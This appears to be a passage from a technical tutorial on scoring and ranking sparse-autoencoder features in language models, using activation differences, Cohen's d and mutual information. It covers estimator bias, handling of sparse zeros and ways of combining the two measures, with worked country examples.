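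Features that rebuild larger states tend to have larger activations, unless the SAE's developers rescaled the states first. *ReSAE* (2026) rescales them by dividing the input at each depth by the root mean square of its entries. Without rescaling, ranking features across layers by raw difference tends to favour those from late layers.

This affects how to read some of the country results. Khanuja and colleagues looked for features across all 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B, weighting each activation difference by mutual information. The main features they list as unique to single countries come from layers 33 to 41, and they list those from layers 0 to 15 separately. They conclude that early layers mostly detect words such as "Indian", while late layers represent cuisine, institutions and politics. The feature descriptions support this conclusion, but the number of late-layer features near the top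 of the ranking is weaker evidence, because larger activations in those layers could also produce it. Ranking each layer separately is a simple precaution, but the ranks then no longer show which layer matters most.

### Rescaling the difference

Researchers have used several formulas to make differences more comparable. Three invented features illustrate what each formula does, assuming equal numbers of texts inside and outside the group.

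- A small feature fires on 60% of the group's texts and 10% of the others, always with an activation of 1.
- A large feature fires on exactly the same texts as the small one, always with an activation of 10.
- A broad feature fires on all of the group's texts and 80% of the others, always with an activation of 10.

Suppose also that the activations of all the SAE's features add up to 100 on an average text in the group and 80 on an average text outside it.

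| Score | Small feature | Large feature | Broad feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | 0.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Cohen's *d* | 1.23 | 1.23 | 0.71 |
| Difference divided by summed variances | 1.52 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Difference in share of total activation | 0.48 points | 4.75 points | 0 points |
| Cohen's *d* times firing rate | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.64 |

**Cohen's *d*** divides the difference by the typical spread of the feature's values within the two groups. With *v* for the variance and groups of equal size,

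*d* = (*m*(*g*) − *m*(*r*)) / √((*v*(*g*) + *v*(*r*))/2)

Multiplying a feature's activations by ten also multiplies their spread by ten, so its score *d* stays the same. This makes *d* suitable for rankings that mix layers.

Ma and colleagues used the standardised difference, *d*, to select candidate reasoning features. The mean *d* of their top 100 features ranged from 0.675 to 1.043, depending on the model, layer and dataset. The ratio of firing rates gave broadly similar results, as did the probability that a random text from one group activates the feature more than a random text from the other. By convention, a *d* of 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, but these labels are only a rough guide here because most of a feature's values are zero rather than spread evenly around a mean.

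Ranking features by *d* ignores how much each feature contributes to the internal state. A feature with tiny activations can reach the top of the ranking if it fires consistently, even if the model barely uses it.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) standardises across features instead. It takes the differences of all features in one comparison, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. This doesn't change the order within a comparison, so features with large activations keep their advantage. It does put separate comparisons on one scale, which allowed the study to average its comparisons of the main set of texts with each of two other sets. The study used raw differences for its permutation test, which shuffles the labels to measure what differences arise by chance. With shuffled labels, the remaining spread is mostly noise from the SAE's reconstruction,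 and dividing by it inflates the scores.

**Dividing by the summed variances** is part of a steering method called SDCV, which Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*:

score = |*m*(*g*) − *m*(*r*)| / (*v*(*g*) + *v*(*r*))

The formula printed in that paper uses one group's variance twice, but *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* gives it with the variances of both groups. The formula is meant to favour features whose values vary little within each group, so that a few outliers do not decide the ranking. But variance is in squared units. Making activations ten times larger multiplies the difference by 10 and the variances by 100, so the score falls to a tenth. That is why the small feature scores 1.52 and the large one 0.15, although they fire on the same texts. The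 scale problem is therefore reversed, with small activations now favoured. Taking the square root of the denominator would fix this.

Zhao and colleagues amplified the features they selected and then computed a steering direction in the usual way. With Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the steering success rate for all six concepts they tested, by 2 to 16 percentage points. They compared these directions with ones computed without selecting any features, so the results don't show whether this formula picks better features than Cohen's *d* would. They also tried selecting from 50 to 50,000 of the 131,072 features, and with the larger numbers the exact order of the top-ranked features hardly matters.

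**The difference in share of total activation** comes from work on image generators. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, wanted to find the features for an object or artistic style so that they could remove it from a model's images. For feature *i*, the score is

*m*ᵢ(*g*) / (Σⱼ *m*ⱼ(*g*) + δ) − *m*ᵢ(*r*) / (Σⱼ *m*ⱼ(*r*) + δ)

Each sum runs over all features, and δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Cywiński and Deja divide by the totals so that features active on many concepts do not dominate. For example, the broad feature's mean rises from 8 to 10, but the total rises from 80 to 100, so its share is 10% in both groups and its score is zero.

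But every feature in a group is divided by the same total, so the large feature still scores ten times as much as the small one. Shares correct for differences between groups and, if you compute them layer by layer, between layers, but not for differences between features. They can also create differences, because they always add up to 100%. A feature that averages 2 both inside and outside the group would have a share of 2% inside and 2.5% outside, so it would appear less active in the group even though its average is the same.

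*ESSI* (Baker, 2026) uses the same score but computes it only on the part of each image that shows the object. This keeps features of the background scenery, which appears with many different objects, from affecting either share. The equivalent for text would be to use only the tokens that express the concept.

**Cohen's *d* times firing frequency** is the score that Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) used in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, a study of models that control robots. Firing frequency is the fraction of samples in which the feature is among the 64 most active. Multiplying by it lowers the rank of features that separate the groups well but seldom fire, and puts the broad feature first in the table. The score works badly when few samples involve the concept. If 5% do, a feature that fires on exactly those samples has a frequency of 0.05, so even a *d* of 4 gives it a score of only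 0.20. A feature that fires on half of all samples with a *d* of 0.5 would score higher, at 0.25.

### What negative differences mean

A negative difference means only that the group's mean is below the reference. When the reference is the mean over all groups, a feature's differences add up to zero, so a feature that is above average for some countries must be below average for others. Since SAE activations normally cannot be negative, the lowest possible difference is minus the reference mean, which occurs for every group in which the feature never activates.

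Khanuja and colleagues call features with strongly below-average activation "suppressed". These include a feature for British people and institutions for East Asian countries, and features for places in China for continental Europe. The researchers conclude that the model represents a culture partly through the absence of features associated with distant cultures.

In the study's toy example, such values arise without any suppression. The rice feature never fires on statements about the United States or the United Kingdom, but its difference for both is −1.56 because Japan alone raises the mean over the three countries to 1.56. The tea feature's difference for Japan is more misleading. The feature fires on one of the three Japanese statements, which mentions green tea, and averages 1.67 for Japan. But the United Kingdom's average of 5.0 raises the overall mean to 2.22, so Japan's difference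 is −0.55. Someone who saw only that number might conclude that the model treats tea as not Japanese.

The published list of suppressed features fits this simpler explanation. The British feature appears as suppressed for both East Asia and South Asia, and two features for places in China appear as suppressed for both continental Europe and the British Isles. A feature that is merely inactive outside its own region would produce the same pattern.

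Active suppression would mean that something in the group's texts lowers the activation of a feature that would otherwise fire. To test for this, a researcher needs texts that mention no country. If the British feature is also inactive on those, its inactivity on Japanese texts is not unusual. The researcher could then compare the encoder's weighted sums, before ReLU turns negative values into zero, to see whether Japanese texts push the feature further below zero than the neutral texts do. A quick check is to use the median of the group means as the reference. The rice feature's median is zero, so its difference for the United States becomes zero too.

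Negative differences are more informative for features that are active in most groups. If a feature's mean activation is similar in 21 countries and close to zero in the remaining one, the negative difference for that last country reflects something about its texts, because no single country has raised the average.

Scores that use absolute values, such as SDCV and the Probeless method of Antverg and Belinkov, mix features that rise in a group with features that fall, so the researcher should record the sign separately. In steering, the sign determines whether to add or subtract the feature's direction. Wang and Koehn selected the three features with the largest absolute differences for each language and kept their signs. Steering with these features raised average accuracy across nine languages from 54.5% to 65.8% on XCOPA, a test of common-sense reasoning. Because positive and negative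 features were used together, the result doesn't show whether the negative ones helped. If a feature is already inactive, it is adding nothing that subtracting its direction could remove.

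## Measuring mutual information between a feature and a label

An activation difference depends on the scale of a feature's activations, so two features that fire on the same texts can have very different scores. Mutual information (MI) doesn't have this problem, because multiplying all the activations by ten doesn't change it. But MI doesn't show whether a feature is more or less active on texts with the label than on texts without it. Researchers also have to estimate MI from a limited number of texts, and some common estimation methods work badly for features that mostly output zero.

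### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. If a label takes its values with probabilities *p*, its entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p* · log *p*

Logarithms to base 2 give the result in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits. If a text is equally likely to belong to either of two groups, the entropy is 1 bit, which one yes-or-no question resolves. If only 10% of texts are about Turkey, the entropy is lower, at 0.47 bits, because guessing "not Turkey" would usually be right. With 22 equally common countries, the entropy is log₂ 22, or 4.46 bits.

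MI is the label's entropy minus the average entropy that remains once you know the feature's activation:

*I*(feature; label) = *H*(label) − *H*(label | feature)

The "Turkey" feature from the first example fires on 60 of 100 Turkey texts and 20 of 900 others. Treating it as simply on or off, the calculation is:

| | Texts | Share about Turkey | Entropy of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All texts | 1,000 | 10% | 0.469 bits |
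| Feature fires | 80 | 75% | 0.811 bits |
| Feature silent | 920 | 4.3% | 0.258 bits |

The average remaining entropy is 0.08 × 0.811 + 0.92 × 0.258 = 0.302 bits, so the MI is 0.469 − 0.302 = 0.167 bits. The label is harder to guess on the texts where the feature fires than across all texts, but the drop in uncertainty on the 920 silent texts outweighs this.

An equivalent formula compares how often each combination of activation and label occurs with how often it would occur if the two were unrelated:

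*I* = Σ *p*(*f*, *l*) · log [ *p*(*f*, *l*) / (*p*(*f*) · *p*(*l*)) ]

Here *f* is the feature's state and *l* is the label. For example, 6% of all cases are Turkey texts on which the feature fires, compared with the 0.8% expected if the feature and label were independent. MI is zero only when every combination of *f* and *l* occurs exactly as often as expected under independence.

The same calculation gives an MI of 0.078 bits for the "any country" feature and 0.034 bits for the "Ankara" feature. "Ankara" ranks last despite its perfect precision because a feature that rarely fires can remove little of the overall uncertainty about the label.

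### An on/off feature and two equal groups

The calculation is simplest when the two groups are equally large. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise gives a formula that needs only the feature's firing rates in the two groups, *p*(A) and *p*(B):

*I* = *H*b(*m*) − ½ *H*b(*p*(A)) − ½ *H*b(*p*(B)), where *m* = (*p*(A) + *p*(B))/2

*H*b is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome:

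*H*b(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

Suppose a feature fires on 60% of the group's texts and 20% of the others. Then *m* is 40%, and

- *H*b(0.4) = 0.971 bits
- *H*b(0.6) = 0.971 bits
- *H*b(0.2) = 0.722 bits
- *I* = 0.971 − 0.486 − 0.361 = 0.125 bits, allowing for rounding.

This is also the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two groups' firing patterns, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. To compute it, you compare each distribution *P* with the average of the two, *M*, using Σ *P* · log(*P*/*M*), then average the two results. In the example, the group's pattern is 60% firing and 40% silent, and the average pattern is 40% firing and 60% silent. The comparison gives 0.117 bits for the group and 0.132 bits for the others, which again average to 0.125 bits. Morise sums this divergence over all features to measure how far apart two collections of texts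 are, then designs steering directions that reduce the total.

If the groups differ in size, MI equals a weighted form of the divergence, as Ross (2014) points out in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*. For example, if the group makes up only 10% of the texts, the same firing rates of 60% and 20% give an MI of 0.048 bits instead of 0.125. MI values from collections with different proportions of the group are therefore not comparable unless the researcher gives the groups equal weight.

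MI has no sign. A feature that fires on 20% of the group's texts and 60% of the others also has an MI of 0.125 bits, even though it is less active in the group. A researcher has to check the activation difference to learn the direction, but that difference can be zero even when the MI is high. For example, a feature might always have an activation of 2 on the group's texts, and an activation of 4 on half of the others and zero on the rest. The activation identifies the group perfectly, so the MI is 1 bit, but the mean activation is 2 for both sets of texts and the difference is zero.

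### Many groups or one group against the rest

With several groups, a researcher can compute MI with the full label, such as the name of the country, or with a yes-or-no label for one group at a time. The toy example from Khanuja and colleagues has nine statements, three per country. A rice feature fires on two of the Japanese statements and a baseball feature on two of the American ones. A tea feature fires on one Japanese and two British statements, and a breakfast feature fires on one statement from each country. Treating the features as on or off gives these values in bits:

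| Feature | Full country label | Japan vs rest | US vs rest | UK vs rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 0.458 | 0.458 | 0.152 | 0.152 |
| Baseball | 0.458 | 0.152 | 0.458 | 0.152 |
| Tea | 0.306 | 0 | 0.252 | 0.179 |
| Breakfast | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the full label, rice and baseball have the same MI, although one marks Japan and the other marks the United States. MI with a many-valued label shows that a feature helps distinguish the groups, but not which group it marks. Khanuja and colleagues selected their features by this kind of MI and relied on the activations to show what was characteristic of each country.

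One-versus-rest MI is computed for a particular group, but it has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a feature indicates membership in the group or absence from it. The tea feature has a higher MI for the United States than for the United Kingdom, although it never fires on an American statement. It is still informative about the American group, because a text that mentions tea cannot be one of the American statements. A researcher who ranked features by MI without checking direction would put tea second on the list of American features.

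Merging groups can also hide information. Tea has an MI of zero for Japan because it fires on one-third of the Japanese statements and one-third of the others. It fires more often for Japan than for the United States and less often than for the United Kingdom, but these differences cancel out when the other two countries are merged. One-versus-rest MI is never higher than MI with the full label, and the two are equal when the feature fires equally often in all the other groups, as rice does for Japan.

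In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) used one-versus-rest MI to find features for eight languages in three language models, and took the sign of each association from the difference in mean activation. They also computed MI with a label for whether the model's response was harmful, which let them compare language features with safety features.

A many-group score is more useful for judging a whole set of features. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, extended the Jensen-Shannon divergence to *k* concepts with equal weight and scaled it to run from 0 to 1:

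separability = √(divergence in bits / log₂ *k*)

On DBpedia, a collection of texts in 14 classes, the average score was 0.405 for the neurons of Gemma-2-2B, 0.621 for an SAE with about 16,000 features and 0.680 for one with about 65,000. But the study gives the highest possible score, 1, to any unit whose activations all fall on one concept, including a feature that fires only once. Rare features may therefore account for part of the SAEs' advantage. The square root also makes weak relationships look stronger. With two concepts, a divergence of 0.01 bits becomes a score of 0.1.

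### Normalised MI, saliency and selectivity

MI cannot exceed the label's entropy, so a rare label has a lower maximum than a common one. Researchers often normalise MI to put different labels on a scale from 0 to 1. They can divide it by the label's entropy, or by the square root of the product of the label's and the feature's entropies. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses the square-root version to measure how closely pairs of SAE features are related.

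| Feature | MI in bits | Divided by label entropy | Divided by √(label entropy × feature entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Turkey" | 0.167 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| "Any country" | 0.078 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| "Ankara" | 0.034 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

Dividing mutual information by the label's entropy doesn't change the ranking of the features, because the label is the same for all of them. Dividing by the square root of the product of the feature's and label's entropies moves "Ankara" ahead of "any country", because a feature that rarely fires has low entropy. Since the ranking can depend on the normalisation, a study that reports "normalised MI" should give its formula.

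Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, built two scores from normalised MI. **Saliency** is the normalised MI between a neuron and a concept. **Selectivity** is the share of the neuron's total saliency that belongs to that concept:

selectivity(neuron, concept) = saliency(neuron, concept) / Σ saliency(neuron, *c*)

The sum runs over every concept *c* on the researcher's list. A neuron with a saliency of 0.3 for heart failure and 0.1 for each of two other conditions has a selectivity of 0.6 for heart failure. If the researcher adds a near-duplicate of heart failure, also with a saliency of 0.3, the selectivity for heart failure drops to 0.375, although the neuron has not changed.

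Adding concepts to the list lowers a neuron's selectivity even if they are irrelevant, because estimates of MI are rarely zero. Suppose a neuron has a saliency of 0.1 for one concept and 0.001 for every other. Its selectivity is 0.81 on a list of 24 concepts and 0.22 on a list of 354.

Knauer and colleagues studied TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data, using records from a hospital emergency department. The concepts were diagnostic codes at three levels of detail: 24 broad categories, 282 narrower ones and 354 specific diagnoses. Fewer than 1% of neurons passed permutation tests for both saliency and selectivity. The neuron-concept pairs that passed formed two clusters, one with higher selectivity for the broad categories and one with lower selectivity for the two more detailed levels. Knauer and colleagues attribute this to the normalisation, so the clusters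 are not evidence that the network represents broad categories more selectively.

### Estimating MI from activations

The formulas use the true probabilities, but a researcher has only a sample of texts. There are three common ways to estimate MI from the sample.

**On/off counts** record how many texts fall into each combination of firing and label. The researcher divides each count by the total and puts the shares into the formula. This is fast and easy to check, but it leaves out how strongly the feature fires. One feature in the previous section fired on half the texts in each group, with an activation of 4 in one group and 2 in the other. Its on/off MI is zero, but its MI calculated from activation sizes is 0.5 bits, because the size identifies the label whenever the feature fires.

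**Binning** divides the activations into ranges and counts the texts in each. Ross tested bins that each contained the same number of data points. The estimates were too high with few points per bin. In the extreme case of one point per bin, each point appears to determine its label completely. The estimates were too low with many points per bin, and the MI is zero when all the points share one bin. The best bin size also depended on how the data were distributed. In two data sets of 10,000 points with different distributions, it was about 100 points per bin for one and about 600 for the other.

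Bins with equal numbers of texts do not suit SAE features. If a feature is zero on 92% of texts, ten such bins would have all nine inner boundaries at zero. Depending on how the software handles repeated boundaries, the result is either an on/off split or a single bin containing everything. It is safer to keep one bin for exact zeros and divide only the positive activations.

**Nearest neighbours** avoid fixed bins. Ross's method works as follows:

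1. Take one text and find its *k*th nearest neighbour in activation among the texts with the same label. *k* is usually 3.
2. Count how many texts with any label lie within that distance. Call this *m*.
3. Compare *k*/*m*, the label's share of the nearby texts, with its share of all texts.
4. Repeat for every text and average the results.

With *N* texts in total and *N*(*l*) with the same label, each text contributes

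ψ(*N*) − ψ(*N*(*l*)) + ψ(*k*) − ψ(*m*)

The digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm but corrects for small counts, so the contribution is roughly log[(*k*/*m*) / (*N*(*l*)/*N*)]. Suppose half of all texts have the label and *k* is 3. If *m* is 6, the label is as common nearby as it is overall, and the contribution is about zero. If *m* is 3, all the nearby texts have the label, and the contribution is about log 2, or 0.69 nats.

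Ross found this method far more accurate than binning, unless the researcher happened to choose the right bin size. However, the tests used continuous values, which almost never repeat exactly.

### What exact zeros do

SAE features have many identical values because they are zero on most texts. Suppose a feature fires on 100 of the group's 500 texts and on none of the 500 others. Its on/off MI is 0.075 nats. In Ross's method, the third-nearest neighbour of a text where the feature is zero is at distance zero, and so are all the other such texts. The method therefore compares *k* = 3 with *m* = 900, as though the text's own label were very rare among its neighbours. The average over all texts is −4.6 nats, although true MI cannot be negative.

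Common software avoids this problem by breaking the ties. The Python library scikit-learn implements Ross's method and, according to its source file *_mutual_info.py*, rescales each feature and then adds random noise, typically about 10⁻¹⁰ in size. The package driada also adds noise of this size before a nearest-neighbour estimate. The noise gives the silent texts slightly different values in a random order, so each one's nearest neighbours are a random sample of all silent texts. In the example, this brings the average estimate back to about 0.075 nats.

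This adds randomness to the estimate. The share of silent texts with each label is known exactly, but the method estimates it from a few random neighbours at a time. Different noise can change the order of weak features, so researchers should fix the random seed and check how much the ranking changes with a different seed. The library also replaces negative estimates with zero. This is sensible for a single feature, but it removes errors below zero and keeps those above, so the average over many features unrelated to the label is too high.

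The storage format can cause a larger error. Researchers often store SAE activations as a sparse matrix, which records only the non-zero values. According to its documentation, scikit-learn's *mutual_info_classif* treats features in this format as discrete by default, so each distinct activation becomes its own category. If an unrelated feature fires on 10% of texts, with a different activation each time, each of those texts is alone in its category, and the category appears to determine the label. With two equal groups, the estimated MI is about 0.1 bits, although the true value is zero. A ranking computed this way would largely reflect how often features fire. Converting the activations to on/off values first avoids the problem.

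*Estimating Mutual Information for Discrete-Continuous Mixtures* (Gao, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) introduces an estimator for data that mix repeated and continuous values. When the distance to a text's *k*th nearest neighbour is zero, the estimator replaces *k* with the number of texts that have exactly the same activation and label. This amounts to using the on/off counts for texts where the feature is off, while the estimator still uses nearest neighbours for other texts.

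They proved that the average estimate approaches the true MI as the sample grows, if *k* also grows, but more slowly. With a small *k*, the estimate can be far off. In the example above, their formula gives about 0.026 nats with *k* = 3 and 0.064 with *k* = 20, while the true value is 0.075. The error comes from the texts on which the feature fires, and a larger *k* won't work for a feature that fires on only a dozen texts.

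In their four simulated experiments, the method was the most accurate or close to it. In one, which mixed repeated and continuous values in equal parts, it was the only method whose error decreased as the sample grew. But the only simulated experiment with extra zeros set just 15% of the values to zero, whereas many SAE features are zero on more than 90% of texts. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) describes the performance of MI estimators on mixed data as less explored and adds test cases for it.

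On/off counts are a sensible starting point for most SAE rankings. If the size of the activations matters, splitting the positive values into two or three bins will often capture the main differences. A more elaborate estimator is worth using only if its results are similar across seeds and values of *k*.

### Why small samples inflate MI

Even on/off counts give MI estimates that are too high on average. In a sample, the firing rate of a feature unrelated to the label will still differ slightly between groups by chance. Any such difference raises the estimate above zero, whichever group has the higher rate, so the errors do not cancel out.

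*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) gives the size of this bias for a table with *r* rows, *s* columns and *N* texts:

bias ≈ (*r* − 1)(*s* − 1) / (2*N*) nats

The formula follows because entropy estimates are too low by about (number of possible outcomes − 1)/(2*N*). MI equals the entropy of the feature plus the entropy of the label minus the entropy of their combination. The combination has *r* × *s* possible outcomes, so its entropy is the most underestimated, and subtracting it makes the MI estimate too high.

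For an on/off feature and the 22 countries and 4,334 texts of Khanuja and colleagues, the bias is (1 × 21)/8,668, or about 0.0024 nats. Comparing one country with the rest on the same texts lowers the bias to 0.0001 nats. With all 22 countries and the activations divided into ten bins, the bias is 0.022 nats.

A bias of 0.0024 nats is tiny compared with the label's entropy of 3.09 nats, and it doesn't change the ranking when it is the same for every feature. It matters when researchers add up many MI values. Khanuja and colleagues rank features by MI and keep the highest until their combined MI reaches a chosen fraction of the total over all features, including those with almost no relationship to the label.

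Suppose that 1,000 features each have a true MI of 0.05 nats and 100,000 others have none. The true total is 50 nats, so a cut-off at 10% of the total should keep 100 features. The bias raises the sum for the informative features to about 52 nats and the sum for the uninformative ones to about 242, so the same cut-off keeps about 560 features. A cut-off at 20% should keep 200 features, but instead keeps all 1,000 informative ones and well over a thousand uninformative ones.

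Real collections also contain features that fire very rarely, and the formula does not work for them. It assumes that there are enough texts in every cell of the table. A common rule of thumb is an expected count of at least five. With 22 equally large countries, a feature needs to fire on about 110 texts to meet it, or 2.5% of the 4,334. The average estimate for an unrelated feature depends on how many texts it fires on:

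| Texts on which the feature fires | Average estimated MI | Bias according to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0007 nats | 0.0024 nats |
| 5 | 0.0019 nats | 0.0024 nats |
| 20 | 0.0028 nats | 0.0024 nats |
| 400 | 0.0024 nats | 0.0024 nats |

A feature that fires on only one text always has a mutual information (MI) of 0.0007 nats, whichever country the text is about. Subtracting 0.0024 would make its MI negative. For a feature that fires on 20 texts, the same correction would be slightly too small.

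The simplest correction is to subtract the formula's bias from each estimate, and *Ranking by Dependence* uses it in the setting of ranking variables.

 In that 2012 paper, the correction has the form *d*/(2*N*), which matches the formula above when *d* is (*r* − 1)(*s* − 1).

*Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* (2023) describes a variant for entropy, called Miller-Madow, that counts only the outcomes that occur in the sample. Applying it to all three entropies changes the result for rare features. If a feature fires on one text, the corrections cancel out and the estimate stays at 0.0007 nats. If it fires on five texts from five different countries, the variant subtracts only 0.0005 nats. The variant therefore avoids negative values here but leaves most of the bias in place. More precise versions of the correction would require the true probabilities, which the researcher does not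 know.

*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) compares four corrections on data from neural networks. When the tables were well filled, subtracting the formula's bias lowered MI by an average of 0.114 bits, less than the variation between training runs. When the tables were thinly filled, it lowered MI by an average of 3.7 bits and produced values as low as −3.2 bits, which are impossible because MI cannot be negative. The other three corrections, including two designed for thinly filled tables, also failed in these cases, but they produced no impossible values to alert the researcher.

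When ranking features, reducing the bias is usually better than correcting it afterwards. One-versus-rest labels and fewer bins reduce it by making the table smaller, and requiring a minimum number of firings removes features for which no correction is reliable. Shuffling the labels and recomputing the MI gives a baseline for each feature that accounts for its firing rate.

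## Combining the two measures and choosing a cut-off

A few very strong activations can produce a large activation difference, and MI doesn't show whether an association is positive or negative. Several studies therefore use both measures, and how they combine them affects which features rank highest.

### Multiplying the difference by MI

Khanuja and colleagues rank each country's features by how far their activation lies above the mean over all countries, "weighted by mutual information score". A table caption in the study shows that this weighting is a product:

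score(*g*) = Δ(*g*) × *I*(feature; country)

The product keeps the sign of the difference, so features that are less active than average for a country go to the bottom of that country's list. It also ranks features lower when their difference comes from only a few texts, because these features have low MI. The score still depends on the scale of the activations, so multiplying a feature's activations by ten also multiplies its score by ten.

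Taking logarithms shows how the two factors share the work. For a positive difference,

log score = log Δ + log *I*

The measure that varies more across features has more influence on the order. If the differences vary by a factor of 5 and the MI values by a factor of 1,000, the features are ranked mostly by MI. A researcher could change the balance by using Δ × *I*^β, where β = 0 gives the plain difference and a large β approaches a ranking by MI. Khanuja and colleagues' formula is the case β = 1, and they don't compare it with other values.

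The two factors also overlap. For an on/off feature, two equally large groups and a weak relationship, MI in nats is approximately *d*²/8, where *d* is Cohen's *d*. For example, a feature that fires on 30% of one group and 20% of the other has a *d*² of 0.054, which gives an estimate of 0.0068 nats. The exact value is 0.0067. Since *d* is the difference divided by the spread, the product is roughly

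Δ × *I* ≈ Δ³ / (8*v*)

where *v* is the average variance within the groups. Multiplying by MI therefore counts the difference again, corrected for variance, and adds little independent evidence. It also follows that there is little point in multiplying MI by Cohen's *d*. That product is about *d*³/8, which puts features in the same order as *d* alone.

Geneticists use a similar product to find genes whose activity differs between two conditions. *Transcriptional regulation prediction of antiestrogen resistance in breast cancer* explains the reasoning. A tiny change can be statistically significant but biologically unimportant, while a large change can vary so much between samples that it fails a significance test. The "π score" combines the two measures. *Differential gene expression analysis tools exhibit substandard performance for long non-coding RNA-sequencing* gives it as

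π = −log₁₀ *p* × |log fold change|

where the fold change is the ratio of a gene's activity in the two conditions. MI plays much the same role as the *p*-value. For on/off features, the usual likelihood-ratio test uses the statistic 2*N* × MI (in nats), so when all features have the same *N* texts and the same label, higher MI means a lower *p*-value.

### Other ways to use both measures

Upadhyaya and Sikdar use the difference only for its sign:

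score = *I* × sign(Δ)

This score doesn't use the size of the difference, so it doesn't depend on the scale of the activations, and features from different layers are easier to compare. It also corrects the American list in the example with rice, baseball, tea and breakfast, where tea came second by unsigned one-versus-rest MI. With the sign added, tea scores −0.252 bits and comes last.

The sign can be unstable when the difference is close to zero. For example, the earlier feature with an MI of 1 bit and a difference of zero always has an activation of 2 in the group and either 4 or zero elsewhere. If a few more of the other texts had an activation of 4, the score would be close to −1, and if a few more had zero, it would be close to +1. The product would stay near zero in both cases, but it would then give a low rank to a feature that identifies the group perfectly.

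For on/off data, a correlation coefficient also supplies a sign and a strength in one number. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, select SAE features by the Matthews correlation coefficient. With the four counts from a two-by-two table, it is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of concept texts and other texts on which the feature fires, and FN and TN are the numbers on which it does not. The "Turkey" feature, with TP = 60, FP = 20, FN = 40 and TN = 880, scores 0.64. The "Ankara" and "any country" features both score 0.30, "Ankara" because it misses most Turkey texts and "any country" because it fires on so many other texts.

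A researcher can also use the measures in two stages. For steering, Khanuja and colleagues keep the features with the highest MI and then weight each one by its plain difference. A feature that barely passes the MI filter gets the same weight as one that passes easily if their differences are equal. Gurnee and colleagues did the reverse to save computing time, keeping the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean difference before calculating MI. This order excludes a neuron with equal means in the two groups, however high its MI.

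A Pareto front avoids setting a weight in advance. A feature is on the front unless another feature beats it on one measure and at least matches it on the other. These invented features show how it works.

| Feature | Difference | MI (bits) | Product | On the front? | Sum of scaled scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.05 | 0.30 | yes | 1.00 |
| B | 4 | 0.12 | 0.48 | yes | 1.07 |
| C | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | yes | 1.00 |
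| D | 3 | 0.08 | 0.24 | no | 0.60 |

Feature D is not on the front because B scores higher on both measures. The feature with the highest product is always on the front, but ranking by the product puts D above C, even though C has the highest MI.

Knauer and colleagues build such a front from saliency and selectivity, both derived from MI. To pick a single best pair of neuron and concept, they rescale each score to run from 0 to 1 and take the pair with the highest sum, which they call the knee point. The last column applies this rule to the invented features, and B has the highest sum. However, the result depends on the highest and lowest scores in the set. If a fifth feature had a difference of 0.5 and an MI of 0.5 bits, B's sum would fall to 0.79, below A's, even though the unscaled scores of A and B, and therefore their products, had not changed.

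In *Gene selection with multiple ordering criteria*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2007) address the same choice in genetics. They note that fold changes and *p*-values often select incompatible sets of genes. They propose three ways of ranking genes in layers, one based on Pareto fronts. Layers make it possible to rank all the features without choosing how to weight the two measures, but features within a layer remain tied.

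### A worked example with three countries

The toy example from Khanuja and colleagues, with three statements about each of three countries, is small enough to follow to the end. These are the activations on the statements for which each feature fires:

| Feature | Japan | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 8, 6 | none | none |
| Baseball | none | 7, 6 | none |
| Tea | 5 | none | 8, 7 |
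| Breakfast | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The label's entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. When the rice feature fires, the statement is always about Japan, so no uncertainty remains. The other seven statements comprise one about Japan and three about each of the other countries, with an entropy of 1.449 bits. Treating the feature as on or off,

*I*(rice) = 1.585 − (7/9) × 1.449 = 0.458 bits

Baseball has the same value because its pattern is the same for another country. Tea fires on one Japanese and two British statements, which have an entropy of 0.918 bits, and is silent on six with an entropy of 1.459 bits:

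*I*(tea) = 1.585 − (3/9) × 0.918 − (6/9) × 1.459 = 0.306 bits

The breakfast feature fires equally often for each country, so its MI is zero. We then multiply each feature's MI by that feature's difference from the mean over the three countries.

| Feature | MI | Japan | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 0.458 | 3.11 → **1.42** | −1.56 → −0.71 | −1.56 → −0.71 |
| Baseball | 0.458 | −1.44 → −0.66 | 2.89 → **1.32** | −1.44 → −0.66 |
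| Tea | 0.306 | −0.55 → −0.17 | −2.22 → −0.68 | 2.78 → **0.85** |
| Breakfast | 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

In each cell, the number before the arrow is the difference and the one after it is the product. The top features are rice for Japan, baseball for the United States and tea for the United Kingdom.

The plain difference would have picked the same three. Weighting by MI lowers tea's score for the United Kingdom from 89% to 60% of rice's score for Japan, because tea also fires on a Japanese statement. The order changes only at the bottom of the American list, where rice and tea swap places.

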